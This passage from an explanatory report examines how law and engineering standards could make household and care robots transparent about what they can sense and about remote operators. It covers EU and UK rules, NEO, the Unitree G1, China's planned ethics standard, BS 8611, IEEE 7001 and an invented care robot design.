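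The move could also weaken Article 50 for some robots. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk AI in this group of products from nearly all its provisions, including Article 50. If that exemption now covers machinery in the same way, Article 50 might not apply to a robot whose AI keeps it from hitting people. The Commission evidently does not expect humanoids in general to be exempt, since it listed them in guidelines it published after lawmakers adopted the omnibus. The omnibus also specifies that AI used only for convenience or to assist users has no safety function, so a robot's conversational software should normally remain subject to Article 50. Relying on the exemption would therefore be a considerable risk for a maker, and would spare it only a one-sentence disclosure.

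These laws also apply to British makers that sell in the EU. Machinery rules also matter in Northern Ireland, where the Windsor Framework, part of the post-Brexit settlement, keeps some EU product law in force. A document before the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the machinery legislation among its subjects.

### Which parts of the duty are already law

The UK and EU versions of the GDPR impose much the same duties on data controllers. In both places, the law is strongest on where data goes and weakest on what a robot can sense at a given moment. Neither has a general rule requiring makers to put a recording light on a robot or show which way its sensors point. Germany's ban on disguised listening devices, which removed the Cayla doll from sale, goes further in one narrow area, and voluntary standards may fill some of the remaining gaps. The table includes duties that will apply from 2027.

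| What people would know | UK: who must do what | EU: who must do what | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine nature | Traders must not mislead consumers about what a product is | AI providers must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | That the robot has no feelings or needs; in the UK, anyone who is not a customer |
| Sensor types and range | Controllers must state what types of personal data they use; traders must give buyers important information | The same, and sellers must describe the types of data before purchase | Direction and range; inactive sensors; guests, if nobody is a controller |
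| Active recording | Controllers must inform people when collecting data; a light is optional | The same, and professional deployers must tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | A signal on the robot; any notice of recordings that a private owner keeps |
| Data destination | Controllers must explain whether they share data | The same, and providers of connected services must tell customers who will use the data and why | Intruders; guests, if only the owner holds the data |
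| Reasons for behaviour | Controllers must explain decisions they make using personal data | The same, and from January 2027 makers of some autonomous machines must have them explain planned actions to operators | Bystanders; most household appliances; in the UK, behaviour that does not involve personal data |

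## Household humanoids and China's proposed ethics standard

No British or EU law specifically requires a robot to show people when a remote operator is watching through its cameras. This matters more now that companies sell humanoids for the home. Humanoids have a head, arms and usually two legs, which lets them use rooms and tools built for people. Most cannot yet do chores reliably, so a remote operator may have to take over.

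Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and give a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. Both figures cover all humanoids, so the number in homes is presumably much smaller.

Some home models do chores and others provide company. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid that it sells as an "emotional companionship" device. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the cheapest version has only part of a torso and costs 119,800 yuan, about $17,600. Within about a week, customers had pre-ordered more than 13,361 robots in the series, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids UBTech sold in 2025. The U1's software recognises more than 20 emotions. People who see its face respond to them can't tell whether it is classifying their expressions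 or where it sends the results.

### NEO and its remote operators

NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the humanoid that has most directly raised the question of remote operators. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026, and that operators would control it at first because it could not yet work entirely by itself.

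Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before orders opened in October 2025. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset controlled the robot during every task she saw it do. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, told her that buyers accept a "social contract", because the company needs data from their homes to improve the product.

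1X is open about its use of remote operators and has described several protections. An operator can connect only with the owner's approval, owners can put parts of the home off limits, and software can blur people in the operator's view. Light rings on the sides of NEO's head show what state the robot is in.

These measures protect the owner much better than a visitor. A babysitter who arrives while NEO is tidying the kitchen hasn't approved anything, and the record of the owner's approval is on somebody else's phone. Of the four measures, only the light rings could alert her to the operator, but she would have to know what each one meant, as with the signals in Windl and colleagues' survey.

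Restricted areas limit only where a robot can walk. If it is kept out of the bedroom, its camera can still see through the open door, and its microphones can still pick up an argument inside. An owner who draws a boundary on a map may think it also limits what the robot can see.

Blurring seems the most useful of these protections for visitors because they don't have to notice or understand it. But a letter on the table or a family photograph may still identify people whose faces are blurred, and an operator may need to see someone clearly to hand them a hot drink safely.

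NEO still depended on operators a year after orders opened. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described hands with touch sensors and fine force control, but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset.

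Better software will reduce the operators' work, but it may make them harder to notice. A household knows that somebody is there if an operator runs every task. But if operators step in only when NEO gets stuck, people will get used to having the robot around unwatched, and a clear signal that an operator is present will matter more. Recordings may also leave the house when no operator is present, because a company can still collect them to train the robot.

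Makers may lose little by telling people that a robot has a human operator. In van Straten, Peter and Kühne's experiment, telling children about the operator did not make them feel less close to the Nao robot. Adults paying $20,000 for a household helper might react differently, but they have even more reason to want to know about an operator.

### What a Unitree G1 sent to outside servers

Owners choose to let an operator in, but a humanoid can also send out data without their knowledge. In *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells mostly to laboratories and developers. Every five minutes, it sent sensor data and information about its own condition to two outside servers without notifying the user. The researchers argued that this breached the GDPR's requirements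 to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people about it.

They also found a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth set-up that allowed somebody nearby to take full control. Every unit used the same encryption keys to protect the set-up process. Yet they called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, which suggests that other commercial robots may be even less secure.

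The transmissions do not show that anyone was watching live video. Mayoral-Vilches also founded a company that sells security for robots, so he has a commercial interest in findings like these. But other researchers can check the findings independently by monitoring what a G1 sends over a network.

Unitree responded publicly in late September 2025, saying that users had found security vulnerabilities and network-related issues, that it had completed most of the fixes, and that updates would follow. It did not make clear whether the five-minute transmissions would stop.

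A recording light would not have helped the G1's users. They needed advance notice, or a setting that blocked the transmissions.

### A plan to write a standard

Companies in China make most of the world's humanoids, and the country now intends to regulate their ethical design. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on ethics. The announcement, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), is open for comments from 3 to 9 December.

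The proposal is still a plan to write a standard, although some news reports called it a draft standard. The nine projects are awaiting approval, and the ministry is collecting feedback on whether to approve them. The standard's final wording could therefore differ a good deal from the summaries.

*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of the ministry's plans. The standard would set common minimum requirements for humanoids from development to recycling. It responds to their rapid spread into home care, medicine, childcare and public services, where they work very close to people. The table compares the main planned requirements with the closest British proposals.

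| Planned Chinese requirement | Closest British proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous reminders that the machine is a robot | Principle 4: machine nature should be transparent | The robot must remind people without being asked |
| No encouraging emotional dependence, and limits on excessive companionship | Principle 4: no deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | No need to show deception or a vulnerable user |
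| One-click switch for emotional modes | Principle 4, public version: no exploiting people through an illusion of emotions | The user can end the display of emotion |
| User confirms intimate physical contact beforehand | None | Concerns touch, which Principle 4 does not mention |
| Unique code that cannot be altered | Principle 5: people can find out who is legally responsible | Identifies the robot, but may not tell the public who is responsible |
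| Informed consent, and automatic protection in private settings | 2017 amendment: do not mislead users about sensors | Limits data collection, whatever people believe |
| Encrypted biometric data, deletion deadlines and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped | Schafer and Edwards's duty to handle information fairly | Does not depend on people's cooperation |

### Reminders, emotions and codes

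The planned reminders go further than the semi-legal wording of Principle 4, which leaves the maker to decide how to be transparent. They would also reach people who would never think to check a register. Tech Times UK's *China Moves to Stop Humanoid Robots From Making People Emotionally Dependent* (2026) describes robots identifying themselves "when powered on", which could mean a single announcement. The Chinese summary is stricter and requires a continuing reminder, but does not specify its form. A permanent label might be enough for a sighted adult but would be useless to a blind one.

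China's science ministry had taken a similar position two days earlier in ethical guidelines for robot research and development. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for easily identifiable markers and oppose imitating human identity in ways that could cause confusion. A company could satisfy both ministries by clearly marking a lifelike companion such as the U1, even if the robot still told its owner that it had missed her.

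The rule against encouraging emotional dependence is meant to deal with that. It would probably also cover the toy with supposed needs in Boden and colleagues' commentary, which is hard to fit under Principle 4. But the Chinese rule would apply even when nobody had deceived or overcharged the user, and the drafters will have to decide when ordinary affection becomes dependence.

The emotional switch lets someone who enjoys the illusion keep it and a relative who finds it disturbing turn it off. It is unclear exactly what the switch turns off. If it stops the robot from sounding affectionate but leaves it analysing people's faces, a user may wrongly think the robot has stopped reading their mood, which is the kind of misunderstanding the 2017 amendment was meant to prevent. A well-drafted clause would require the switch to turn off both, or require the maker to tell users that the face analysis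 continues.

The unique code resembles the licence that Boden and colleagues suggested for Principle 5. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that the code is meant to trace an ethics incident back to whoever is responsible. Principle 5 would give the public a way to find that person. If only officials can look up the Chinese code, an injured visitor could report the robot but would have to wait for them to identify its operator. The Chinese plan would also give duties to developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers, whereas Principle 5 calls for one legally responsible person. Spreading duties this widely reflects how many companies may be involved in a humanoid, but it also makes it easier for each party to blame another.

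### Whether people would learn about sensors and operators

None of the published summaries mentions a duty to tell people what a humanoid can sense or when a remote operator is connected. The standard could still include such a duty, because 周 and 张 end their list of requirements with a Chinese word meaning "and so on". Such duties might fit better in two of the other eight planned standards, which cover sensitive personal data and data recording.

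The requirement for informed consent could lead to some disclosure about sensors, since nobody can give informed consent to recording without knowing about it. It is unclear whose consent the robot would need. If the owner's consent is enough, a guest will be no better informed than one in Britain.

Automatic protection in private settings would help guests more, because it should work whether or not they know about the camera. But the robot has to determine which settings are private. If it does this by recognising that somebody is undressing, it has already processed images of them. It could instead use a map of the home to turn off its camera at the bathroom door, but that wouldn't protect a person who changes in the living room.

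The plan works poorly for remotely operated robots. If a humanoid like NEO keeps reminding a visitor that it is a robot while an operator watches her through its cameras, she may conclude that no human can see her. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act carries the same risk. Adding a second message whenever an operator connects would fix this, and should be easy for a maker that controls the connection.

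Under the science ministry's guidelines, robots should allow manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can pause, adjust or stop them. This is sensible for safety, but it also makes human control a normal part of how a robot works. Xinhua's report mentions no requirement to tell people nearby when control is transferred.

Which robots the ethics standard covers could also depend on how it defines a humanoid. In August MIIT published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the draft defines humanoids as AI-driven machines of human-like form that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". If the ethics standard used the same definition, the maker of a robot that relied on operators for complex tasks might argue that the rules did not apply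 to it. The definition would certainly exclude a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner and probably a robot seal, even though a wheeled robot with a camera can film a family just as well as a legged one.

### The case for binding rules

The U1 shows why voluntary restraint may not be enough. Two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative in July to guide the development of companion humanoids, and UBTech insists that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". But UBTech's customers pay for emotional companionship, so the company benefits when they become attached. A maker that discourages attachment could lose sales to one that encourages it. A mandatory standard would hold both to the same rule.

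Visitors need binding rules even more than owners do. Buyers can choose a robot with better privacy if makers describe their products honestly, but a babysitter or a home nurse has no part in the purchase, so competition gives companies little reason to spend money on a signal for them.

A Chinese standard could also affect homes elsewhere. Tech Times UK cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that China accounts for more than 90 per cent of the global humanoid market. Companies might fit the same switch and code to every robot they make, because separate versions cost money. But they could remove the features from exports, so UK households can't be sure of getting them.

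### The case against

China's rules for AI companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, ban services from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors and require safeguards for adults. In response, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion features on some of their chatbots, which went further than the rules required for adults. Zhao Wei, a law student, told *The Guardian* that she was "heartbroken" to lose the AI boyfriend she had talked to every day since January. Humanoid makers may be just as cautious if they can't tell how much companionship counts as "excessive".

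Zhao knew she was talking to software, so nobody had deceived her about its nature. Her case suggests that reminders do little to prevent attachment. This weakens the argument for using them to protect people against dependence, but not the argument for telling people about cameras.

Critics could also reasonably object to how China is drafting the standard. Stan reports that the humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to write it. They know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in requirements that their products already meet. Unitree's involvement is awkward after the findings about the G1. The public has only seven days to comment on the plan, though a longer consultation on the full text could make up for this.

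Another objection is that household humanoids are too new for fixed rules, since nobody yet knows which designs will last. This is a good reason not to prescribe the colour of a light, but a much weaker reason to let a maker hide an operator, because people will want to know who can see into their homes whatever the robot looks like. The August guideline would allow the standards to be updated as the industry changes.

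The case for making a requirement mandatory is strongest where an inspector can check compliance. An inspector can connect a remote operator to a robot and see whether people in the room can tell, or search a scrapped robot for data that its maker should have erased. No comparable test shows whether a robot has made someone too dependent on it. MIIT would do better to start with the requirements that an inspector can check, and add one on remote operators, before trying to limit how attached people may become to robots.

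## A transparency duty applied to a home care robot

A maker told that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" has to guess how much transparency is enough, and an inspector can't check the requirement until someone writes it in specific terms. Since 2010, engineers have written voluntary standards that break this requirement into smaller decisions. When a designer applies these standards to a particular robot, their gaps become obvious, mostly around sensors and remote operators.

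### BS 8611 and a talking teddy bear

The British Standards Institution first published BS 8611 in 2016 as *Guide to the ethical design and application of robots and robotic systems*. Winfield notes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that it incorporates the Principles. Designers use the standard to carry out an ethical risk assessment, which works like a safety assessment but covers more kinds of harm. They look for hazards, judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decide how to reduce it. The 2016 edition defined an ethical harm as anything that could damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment, and listed 20 hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and addiction.

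BSI published the current edition, *Ethical design and application of robots and robotic systems*, on 27 March 2023. The 30-page document costs £232, covers a robot's whole life and is aimed mainly at designers and managers. It is still a guide, so it has no requirements that a robot could fail to meet.

Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary teddy bear that chats with a child. Its eyes are working cameras, and parents can watch, listen and speak through it remotely. Winfield and Winkle saw a high risk that the child would not know when a parent was present through the bear. The child might tell the bear a secret, believing nobody else could hear, or confide something she wanted her parents to know when they were not listening. *RoboTed* proposes that the bear announce the change of mode and that parents speak in their own voices. The bear would then use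 its synthetic voice only when running by itself. Makers could apply the same rule to paid remote operators.

A weaker suggestion of theirs was to explore a function in which RoboTed "needs to sleep now", to stop a child from playing obsessively. This would give a toy a pretend need of the kind Boden and colleagues warned about, although the purpose here is to protect the child rather than to make money. Having the bear announce the end of playtime would serve the same purpose without the pretence.

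Winfield and Winkle admit that the method is subjective and depends on how well a design team can imagine things going wrong. They added several hazards missing from BS 8611, including weak security and the lack of a data log. A maker that used only the 2016 list could have overlooked both.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, took a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard sets requirements that a system either meets or does not. It covers care robots and is free to read.

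The details here come from the draft standard that *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described in July 2021. The draft has a separate scale for each of five groups, because different people need different information. An old woman, for example, does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. Each scale runs from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that anyone could achieve.

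| Group | Level 1 | Examples of higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | 2: an interactive guide; 3: answers to "why did you just do that?"; 4: answers to "what would you do if…?" |
| General public and bystanders | The robot is unlikely to pass for anything else and identifies itself | 2: cues to where the sensors are, and public information on what data it stores and why |
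| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the maker tested the robot, with a technical specification | 3: a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | A recording of the situation around the robot | 2: a log of sensor readings, commands and movements; 3: decisions too, in a standard format; 4: reasons for the decisions; 5: tools for viewing the log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | 2: an ethical risk assessment; 3: a process of ethical governance; 4: complete audit trails |

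A robot that reaches level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3. The user levels don't require this, so a maker may provide the interactive guide without the manual. The draft did not define level 5 for users.

Level 1 for the public is close to Principle 4. The level 2 example, an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, is closer to Schafer and Edwards's amendment than the laws are, because the cues are on the robot, where any visitor can see them. But a visitor who sees a mark showing where a sensor is cannot tell that the sensor detects heat, or how far it reaches.

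A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues accept that saying only that a robot "is compliant" would be misleading, and want makers to report the level for each group. They recommend choosing those levels through an ethical risk assessment, for example using BS 8611.

A deeper weakness is that people may not understand a feature even when an assessor has confirmed that it is present. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) quotes a definition of transparency that depends on how well users understand a robot's ability, intent and constraints. Under that definition, a maker would have to test people's understanding as well as the product. Some participants took the panels on Pepper's table for beams of vision, so the panels would have failed such a test even though an assessor would have counted them as a feature.

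Most evidence that anyone uses IEEE 7001 comes from research. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) draws on the draft standard, and the survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites the published version. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard also complements CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency and privacy. But no robot maker appears to have published an IEEE 7001 assessment of a product on sale.

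### A flight recorder for robots

The higher transparency levels for investigators depend on a log. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives a fictional example of why this matters. A care robot is supposed to call for help if an old woman falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering aimlessly. Her family want to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm. Without a log, they depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for answers, and the manufacturer may not know what happened.

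*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft specification for the recorder. The recorder stores one record about the robot, including its maker and the contact details of the person responsible for it, which would help to satisfy Principle 5. It then adds timestamped records of what the robot does, overwriting the oldest when the memory is full. The suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

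This one-way design conflicts with another of the draft's aims, which is for the log to help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" The robot would then have to read its own recorder, as acknowledged in a footnote. A maker could avoid this conflict by sending each decision to both the sealed recorder and a short working memory that the robot can read.

The draft also makes the fields for sensor readings and decisions optional, so a recorder could comply with it and store almost nothing useful. It has no field for remote operators, although a maker could record operators' connections in a field the draft lets makers define. The group published this draft, version 0.1, for comment, and the black box still seems to be mainly a research tool.

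Investigators need more than a log to explain an accident. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, treat the log as one source of evidence alongside witnesses and experts, and do not regard the robot's own account as neutral. They planned to stage mock accidents and hold a mock inquiry to work out what had happened. Nobody currently has the job of running a real inquiry when a care robot is involved in an accident in someone's home.

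### Transparency after the sale

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, use the same phrase as Schafer and Edwards for a wider task. They write about AI systems that make decisions, such as those that remove posts from social media, and they model their approach on privacy by design. They propose nine principles in three phases:

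- *Design:* plan for transparency from the start, treat it as part of the whole system, and suit the information to its audience.
- *Information:* explain what data the system uses and how, the criteria for its decisions, and the risks.
- *Management:* let outsiders inspect the system, answer questions and complaints, and report regularly on how it performs.

The last phase adds most to the standards. Felzmann and colleagues would count it as a failure of transparency if a robot's maker labelled every sensor correctly but ignored a visitor who emailed to ask what happened to a recording. They want companies to publish the phone number or email address of a qualified person and to answer individual questions in good time.

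They also warn that disclosure can shift responsibility onto people who lack the time or knowledge to use the information. Companies can then treat users as having accepted risks they never understood. Kaminski found a similar danger in American privacy cases.

Felzmann and colleagues say that their framework contains no technical tools, so an engineer could not use it to decide where to put a light. It is most useful for checking whether a maker has thought about who will receive each piece of information and what they can do with it.

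### An invented care robot

This example uses an invented robot. It is 1.2 metres tall, moves on wheels and works in the home of an 84-year-old woman with poor balance and a failing memory. It fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls. A nurse visits twice a week, and her grandchildren come on Sundays.

The maker should first list everything the robot can sense, including through sensors that the software does not yet use. The list should describe each ability in ordinary words, next to what a visitor would probably assume the robot can sense.

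| Part | What it does | Likely mistake | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face with two cartoon eyes | Senses nothing | The robot looks where the eyes look | Replace the eyes with the real camera |
| Camera | Films 70 degrees ahead | It sees as widely as a person | Set the lens in a deep socket that matches its view |
| Laser scanner | Measures distances all round, even in the dark | The robot cannot detect anyone behind it | Put a contrasting band round the body, with a short label |
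| Heat sensor | Detects warm bodies all round | Switching off the lamp gives privacy | Fit a narrower sensor beside the camera |
| Microphones | Pick up speech, even from the next room | It listens only when someone speaks to it | Add a switch and a light |
| Internet link | Sends speech to remote computers and lets operators connect | Whatever the robot hears stays in the robot | Announce operators, and show when speech leaves |

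Making the list before the design is final lets the maker remove sensing the robot does not need. The robot needs a heat sensor to tell a person on the floor from a heap of clothes, but it can turn round to look, so the sensor does not have to cover every direction. People can avoid a narrower sensor by stepping aside, and the maker no longer has to find a symbol for all-round heat sensing that visitors would understand.

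Replacing the cartoon eyes may make the robot less charming. The maker could keep a smile or moving eyebrows, since neither suggests where the robot is looking. The maker should then ask people who have never seen the robot what they think it can see and hear, and change the design if they are wrong.

### Lights, voices and visitors

The camera and its indicator light should share a power supply, so that software cannot film with the light off. Microphone use is harder to signal, because the robot has to listen for a cry for help all day, and people would learn nothing from a light that is always on. The maker could use a small separate chip that recognises a few words, such as "help" and the robot's name, and has no internet connection. The main microphones would get power only after the chip detects one of those words, so their light would indicate that speech may be leaving the house.

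The signal for remote operators has to depend on software, because wiring cannot detect whether a human is watching remotely. Before the operator sees anything, the robot should say aloud that a person is about to connect. It should repeat this if somebody else comes in, and show a distinct light until the operator disconnects. Operators should speak in their own voices, as Winfield and Winkle suggested for parents.

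The nurse and the grandchildren need to know about the robot before it films them. A card by the front door and a label on the robot can carry two sentences on what it senses and who may be watching. The robot could also introduce itself to newcomers by speaking whenever the front door opens. It should not use face recognition to identify them, because analysing visitors' faces would itself intrude on their privacy.

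Visitors also need a way to act on what they learn. A large button on the robot could close the camera's shutter, cut the main microphones and shut out operators for an hour, while the small chip kept listening for a cry for help. Someone who wanted to rob or hurt the woman could press the button too, so the robot should record each press, and she should be able to cancel it by voice.

### The public record and the robot's answers

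Anyone should be able to scan a code on the robot, or ring a printed number, and reach a public record of the product. It would list the robot's sensors, where recordings of speech are sent and how long they are kept, when operators may connect, the name of the responsible person, and the results of the tests with strangers. Boden and colleagues imagined a register like this. Here it would add detail to the signals on the robot, so it would matter less that few people look things up. Data protection law already requires a company that receives the recordings to explain much of this.

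When the woman asks why the robot came into her bedroom, it should say what it sensed as well as why it came: "I heard the word 'help', and I came to check whether you had fallen." This tells her, when she can use the information, that the robot can hear through the wall. The robot should leave anything private, such as a conversation about money, out of what it tells the nurse.

The robot's answer has to come from its record of the decision, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything, including an action caused by a fault. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a system, and a plausible but false explanation would be worse than "I don't know".

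After every software update, the maker should go through the list again. An update could start using the existing heat sensor to track sleep, or the existing microphones to judge mood, without changing anything a visitor can see. Winfield and Winkle recommend repeating the ethical risk assessment throughout a product's life. For this robot, any new use of a sensor should stay off until the woman, or someone she has chosen to act for her, agrees to it. The maker should also correct the public record, the door card and the spoken notice before the feature goes live.

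### Levels for the invented robot

With these features, the maker could aim for the following levels.

| Group | Level | Main evidence | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 and 3 | Manual, interactive guide and spoken answers | A laboratory that stages events and compares the robot's answers with its log |
| General public and bystanders | 2 | Spoken introduction, sensor markings and public record | A consumer group that tests the robot on strangers |
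| Safety certifiers | 3 | Test results and a simulation | A safety certification body |
| Accident investigators | 4 | Log of decisions and the reasons for them | Independent investigators in a staged accident |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certificate, risk assessment, governance process and audit trail | An outside auditor |

The hospital vacuum cleaner in Winfield and colleagues' example needed only level 3 transparency for investigators, because it had few behaviours and did not learn. A robot that decides whether a woman has fallen should also record its reasons, so that investigators can find out why if it misses a fall.

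The drafters give "What would you do if I fell down?" as an example of a level 4 question from a user. It is a good question to ask this robot, but a wrong answer could be dangerous if the user relied on it. The maker should claim level 4 only after checking the robot's answers against what it does in practice.

Makers can carry out these assessments themselves, and many would probably not seek outside checks. Those checks matter most for bystanders, who have no contract with the maker and rarely a chance to complain. The bystander levels also cover little about remote operators. Level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as an autonomous system, which could mislead visitors about operators, as the reminders planned in China could. The operator announcement therefore has to go beyond what the standard requires.

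### One possible wording of Principle 4

An amended Principle 4 that covered this robot might read:

> Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design or use a robot to exploit people through false beliefs about what it is, feels or needs. A robot's appearance and behaviour should not mislead anyone near it about what it can sense. People near a robot should be able to tell, without reading a manual or signing in to an account, that it is a machine, what it can sense, when it is recording or transmitting, and whether a person elsewhere is watching or listening through it, or controlling it. If showing a sensor's position would create a serious danger, the maker may hide the position but should still disclose that the sensor exists and what it can detect.

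A version for the general public could be much shorter: "A robot should not fool you about what it is, what it can sense or who is watching."

The phrase "anyone near it" includes bystanders, whom "users" would leave out. "Design or use" covers both the maker and a dishonest carer, and "feels or needs" covers the toy whose owner pays to keep it happy. An adult who enjoys a robot's pretend affection can continue to do so, because the first duty forbids exploitation but allows illusion. The last sentence keeps Schafer and Edwards's safety exception but stops makers from using it to hide a sensor altogether.

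"Should be able to tell" is the hardest part of the duty to satisfy. No design will make everything clear to people with advanced dementia, so the duty there has to mean informing their carers. For everyone else, a maker could show compliance by publishing how many people unfamiliar with the robot understood it correctly. A regulator or trade body would have to decide how many is enough.

The wording leaves out what companies do with recordings. That belongs under Principle 2, which already covers privacy, and adding it here would make this long rule even longer.

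### Objections from makers and households

Makers will object to the cost. Wiring a light to a camera is cheap if engineers plan it from the start, and the narrower heat sensor may save money. Tests with strangers, a simulation and outside audits are expensive, especially for a start-up. If a small company cannot afford everything, it should cut the higher transparency levels for lawyers before anything that visitors rely on.

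Cost also explains why few makers may adopt transparency measures voluntarily. Felzmann and colleagues accept that companies may ignore transparency by design if they have too little economic, social or legal reason to adopt it. Winfield points out that governments can make a voluntary standard matter by requiring it in the contracts they award. Councils could do this when they buy or fund care robots, specifying level 2 for bystanders and a signal for remote operators.

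Trade secrets are a weaker objection, at least for sensors. A competitor can buy the robot and take it apart, so hiding the heat sensor mainly conceals it from the people it senses. A company may have good reason, though, not to publish how its software recognises a fall. Felzmann and colleagues describe work by Kroll and colleagues on systems whose properties outsiders can check without seeing the code or the data. An inspector could use such a method to confirm that no speech leaves the robot until the small chip has detected one of the few words it recognises.

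Security is harder to reconcile with openness. Winfield and colleagues admit that a lack of transparency is often a first line of defence, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also notes that the two can conflict. A burglar could learn from the public record that the camera films only 70 degrees ahead. But the record need not include network addresses, passwords or details of unrepaired flaws, which would be far more useful to an intruder. The family should not rely on the robot as a burglar alarm if it protects the home only while nobody knows where its camera points.

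Many people will ignore the warnings. Winfield and colleagues repeat a finding from older research on industrial robots that people often misread or overlook labels, and many laptop users in Portnoff and colleagues' experiment missed the webcam light. This is a good reason not to rely on notices for the household's privacy. The narrower heat sensor, the small chip and the shutter that closes when the robot is idle protect the nurse even if she never reads the card. Warnings are still useful for the few events that matter most, such as an operator connecting, because people are more likely to notice something that happens rarely.

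The strongest objection is that the log could become the surveillance that the rest of the design tries to prevent. At the draft's suggested rate, a robot that ran all day would store 8,640 camera images, many of them showing a woman in her own home. Even without pictures, a record of the robot's movements could show when she gets up at night. For RoboTed, Winfield and Winkle proposed storing the data only on the robot and keeping only the last few hours.

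A log of only a few hours may not be enough. If the robot fails to notice a fall on Friday evening and the nurse finds the woman on Sunday, the robot will have overwritten the evidence. Saving the log whenever the robot detects a fall would not help, because investigators need to explain why it missed one. The maker could instead leave out pictures and sound, which are optional in the draft, and keep the written record of readings and decisions for a week. At one record every two seconds, that is about 300,000 short entries, which would fit easily on a small memory card.

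The log should stay encrypted on the robot, and opening it should require the consent of the woman or her representative, unless a court orders otherwise. Aviation offers a useful model for limiting how the log is used. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. A care robot's log could not follow this rule completely, since IEEE 7001 also counts lawyers among the people who need evidence, and an injured woman may want to sue. But the maker could promise never to use the log for advertising, training its software or checking how long the nurse stayed.
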